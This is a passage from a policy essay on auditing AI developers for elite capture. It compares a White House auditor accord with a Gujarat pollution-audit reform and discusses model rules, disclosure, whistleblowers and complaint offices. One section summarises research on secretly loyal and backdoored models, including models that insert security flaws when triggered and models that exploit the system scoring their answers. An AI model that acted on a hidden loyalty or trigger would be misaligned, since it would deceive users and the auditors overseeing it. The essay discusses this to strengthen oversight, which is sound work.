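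In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Under that agreement, each company chooses, and presumably pays, the firm that audits it. The table compares this arrangement with the one in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The AI company |
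| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | Presumably the AI company |
| Who repeats the auditor's tests | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody has announced a plan |
| Who receives the report | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |

On these points the accord resembles the system that failed, and in one respect it is weaker. Gujarat's regulator saw the reports, but none of the accord's four commitments, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to show the report to the government or the public. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the boards' independent review as a safeguard, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Directors can replace a chief executive who ignores a bad report, but their main duty is to the company and its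 shareholders.

The commitments also don't specify what auditors may see. An auditor could get the model's weights, its training data and the staff's messages, or only a customer account and a slide presentation. Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with inspections of very different quality, and an auditing firm could assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the Gujarat results support the argument.

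*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that auditors who do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't. Such undercutting seems to have happened in Gujarat, where the market price of an audit fell below the cost of an honest one.

The timetable is awkward too. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the 31 January deadline for putting in place minimum internal standards for the controls those auditors will assess. The White House said only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

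The companies could still copy the Gujarat reform. They would pay into a common fund, and a public lottery would assign each of them an auditor from an approved list. A second evaluator would repeat a fifth of the tests, and auditors whose results didn't match the second evaluator's would earn less. Repeating a test should be easier than it was in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the auditor tested.

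But the copy must match the model that customers use. Gujarat's factories knew when the auditors were coming and could switch on their pollution equipment for the day. An AI company could give its auditor a better-behaved version, so the auditor should also run some of the tests through ordinary customer accounts.

Someone would have to approve the list of auditors, and that power would be worth capturing. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have already attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. A government could use such complaints to exclude auditors who might embarrass it. There may also be too few qualified firms for a lottery to make much difference. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems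 are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Even honest auditors might never look for elite capture. Their task under the accord is to assess controls on risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. The accord also mentions the models' alignment, which could include whether an assistant secretly favours its owner, but not who got early access or on what grounds. Truthful reports may also change less than they did in Gujarat, where a regulator could close a factory. Audits of Brazilian mayors and Indonesian road projects likewise seem to have worked mainly because officials feared prosecution or losing office.

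### Published rules on whom an assistant serves

To judge whether an assistant treats users fairly, an auditor needs a standard to compare it with. Two developers have published one. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes between Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products with Claude) and users (the people who use those products). An operator may limit what Claude does, for example by restricting it to questions about cooking, but may not turn it against users.

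The constitution gives users some protections that an operator can't remove. Claude should tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. It shouldn't deceive them in ways that damage their interests, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that, within limits OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest evidence of it.

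Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's rules first, then the deploying business's instructions, then the user's. Some ranking like this is unavoidable, since a bank can't let customers instruct its assistant to waive their overdraft fees. The ranking becomes a problem when the business uses its position to mislead people.

The contractor that runs the farm assistant might accept money from a fertiliser company. Instructing the assistant to say that rival brands damage the soil would be plain deception, which Claude's constitution rules out. An instruction to discuss only the company's products is harder to judge, because a shop may reasonably limit its assistant to what it sells, but farmers expect a ministry's adviser to compare brands. A ministry could settle the matter in its contract by requiring the assistant to name any company that paid for a recommendation.

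Specific rules are easier to enforce than general values. A researcher can test whether an assistant admits that it can't help by asking it about a forbidden topic 200 times. It is much less clear what would count as a failure of "care". OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance in October because it thinks that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. That may produce better assistants, but it also makes violations harder for outsiders to prove.

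Both companies write their own rules and can change them. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company has other models for specialised uses, so a ministry or an army may be using a model under rules that no outsider has read. Publishing the rules still gives users something definite to complain about, which people refused early access to a restricted model don't have.

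### Looking for a hidden loyalty

A developer could publish excellent rules and train the model to break them when it matters. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call this a secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its users or the law but advances the interests of one person or group. They worry most about military systems, and about models that pass the loyalty on to successors they help train. A commercial model with a secret loyalty might negotiate normally with everyone except its owner's competitors.

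Researchers have built models with hidden behaviour to test whether anyone can detect or remove it. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained a model to stop misbehaving in examples they had found, it sometimes got better at recognising its trigger instead.

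*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) was more encouraging. The researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams who didn't know this to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed.

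One exercise with four teams can't show how often audits would succeed, and someone hiding a loyalty would also try to clean up the training data. But the result suggests that the accord leaves a serious gap by not specifying what auditors may see. An auditor with only a customer account could easily miss a hidden loyalty.

Slanted answers are harder to detect when they are rare. Suppose an assistant gives slanted advice only to people in a dispute with one particular company, and that this applies to one question in 10,000. An auditor who asks 5,000 randomly chosen questions has only a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one slanted answer (1 − 0.9999^5,000 = 0.39), and that answer would probably look like an ordinary mistake. Asking about likely beneficiaries, such as the developer's investors or the governing party, would improve the odds, but an auditor may not guess the right one.

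Catching the people who plant a loyalty may be easier than finding it in the finished model, because somebody has to write the training examples or alter the scoring. If a developer records every such change and requires a second employee to approve it, a plotter needs an accomplice or has to get past the security system. These controls offer less protection if the chief executive orders the change and everyone involved is afraid to refuse.

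### What companies disclose and what insiders can report

Outsiders know little about who uses the best models before the public does. In June, Anthropic said it had given 150 more organisations access to Mythos, according to Fortune (2026), which said the earlier partners included big technology companies and banks. A hospital that was refused access couldn't tell from that number and those categories whether a less important organisation got in.

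Developers could publish each partner's name, the date it got access and the reason. Attackers might use such a list to choose targets, since it would show who was repairing software and perhaps who was not. To reduce this risk, a developer could give the full list to a court or an independent inspector at once and publish it when the restriction ended. For GPT-5.6, this would have delayed publication by only 12 days.

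A company's own staff can have access to an unreleased model for much longer than any partner. An executive could use the model to plan a lobbying campaign or prepare for a negotiation with a regulator, and this use would not appear in a list of partners. A useful disclosure would cover how many employees can use each unreleased model, who can remove its safeguards, and how much computing power the company uses for work other than research.

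California already has a narrower requirement under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53. Large developers must send a state office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the law defines a catastrophe as something like a mass-casualty weapon or a billion dollars of damage, so using a model for lobbying wouldn't count. Even so, how California implements the law affects AI governance elsewhere, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026).

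Employees may know what the disclosures leave out, but they can lose money or their jobs for speaking up. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. In the Sahelian village association described earlier, the accountant who helped expose the leader's fraud lost his job, and the leader stayed in his post.

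SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report internally. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an engineer on the advertising team who finds that the assistant steers tenants towards an investor's flats. California's general whistleblower law might, but only if she reasonably believed that the steering was illegal.

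A law against elite capture would therefore need to protect reports about whom an assistant serves and who gets access to it, whichever team the employee works on. It should also cover contractors, who do much of the training and testing. Employees also need somewhere to take a report, and a board committee is a poor choice if the complaint is about the chief executive the board appointed.

### Giving users somewhere to complain

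Each user sees only their own answers from an assistant, so they can't easily tell whether others get better ones. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with the weaker agent didn't notice that they got worse deals. A complaints office that relied on users' reports would therefore mostly hear about problems users can notice on their own, such as rude answers and broken logins.

The office could do better by putting people's questions to other assistants. Suppose 300 farmers ask the ministry's assistant which fertiliser to buy, and it recommends one brand to 270 of them. Given the same questions, three other assistants each recommend that brand 60 to 100 times. The gap wouldn't prove favouritism, because the brand might suit local soils, but it would justify asking to see the contractor's instructions and payments. The office could also contact a random sample of users instead of waiting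 for complaints, as Telangana's call centre did when it phoned farmers.

To investigate properly, the office would need records of which model answered and under what instructions. It would also need a remedy, such as cancelling the contract. The European Union's AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach. But it gives users no general right to an assistant that puts their interests first, so a farmer who received slanted advice might have no breach to report.

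Keeping people's conversations for inspection creates another danger, because a ministry could read them to find out who is criticising it. Letting users decide whether to hand over a conversation would reduce that risk but make the record less complete.

### Can AI help citizens watch officials?

AI can also help detect the older kind of elite capture. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025) used the results of Brazil's audit lottery to train a program that predicts corruption from a municipality's budget. They then tested it on audited municipalities kept out of the training data. In their simulations, auditors who followed the predictions would find almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as auditors who chose at random. The gain was similar when the researchers required equal audit rates across political parties,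 a rule that would make it harder to use the program against the opposition.

The program depends on the audit lottery it might replace, because random audits supplied examples of honest and corrupt municipalities that no politician had selected. If auditors visited only the places the program flagged, they would stop learning about the rest, and a mayor with a low score could steal without being audited. Mayors might also learn which budget lines raise their score and move the money elsewhere.

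Mixing the two methods avoids most of this. Suppose 100 random audits would find 30 corrupt municipalities and 100 targeted ones would find 60. Eighty targeted audits and 20 random ones would find about 54, and every mayor would still face some risk of being audited.

Governments don't have to run such programs themselves. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers began building one called Rosie, which searched the expense claims of members of Congress for suspicious items and posted them on Twitter. It could do this because Congress published the claims.

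Chatbots may help more people claim what they are owed, though the evidence is still thin. Citizens Advice, a British charity network, has tested an assistant called Caddy that drafts answers for its advisers on matters such as benefits and debt. A supervisor approves each draft before the adviser uses it. In 2025 the UK government reported that about 80 percent of the drafts were ready to use and that advisers could answer in half the time. These figures don't measure whether anyone received more money. They also come from a service with trained advisers and supervisors, whose help a claimant using a chatbot alone wouldn't have.

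New York City's experience shows what can happen without a supervisor. The Markup reported in March 2024 that the city's official chatbot for businesses was telling employers they could take a share of workers' tips and landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. There is no reason to think the city intended this, but the errors favoured employers and landlords over the workers and tenants the laws protect.

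People also use AI to challenge decisions. Many more Americans have been suing without a lawyer since ChatGPT appeared, although those whose complaints look AI-written don't win more often. In November 2025, The Guardian reported on Objector, a service in Britain that charges £45 to find grounds for opposing a planning application and draft the objection. A tenant could use it to fight a demolition, and a homeowner could use it to keep cheap flats off the street. In many places homeowners already have more influence over planning than the people who would live in the new flats, so a tool that helps everyone object may add to the homeowners' advantage.

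Officials can use AI too, to handle what the public sends them. The UK government has built a tool called Consult that sorts responses to public consultations by theme, and first used it in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It could help officials notice a good argument they would otherwise have missed, but it could equally help them group 10,000 objections under one heading and give them no further thought. A less scrupulous government could use AI to search its employees' messages for whoever spoke to a journalist, or to predict which claimants are likely to give up after one refusal.

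Officials also have the advantage of holding the records. Rosie worked on published expense claims, and the Brazilian predictions relied on published budgets and audit reports. Even with an excellent assistant, a citizen can't check decisions about early access to frontier models if the government doesn't publish its records of them.
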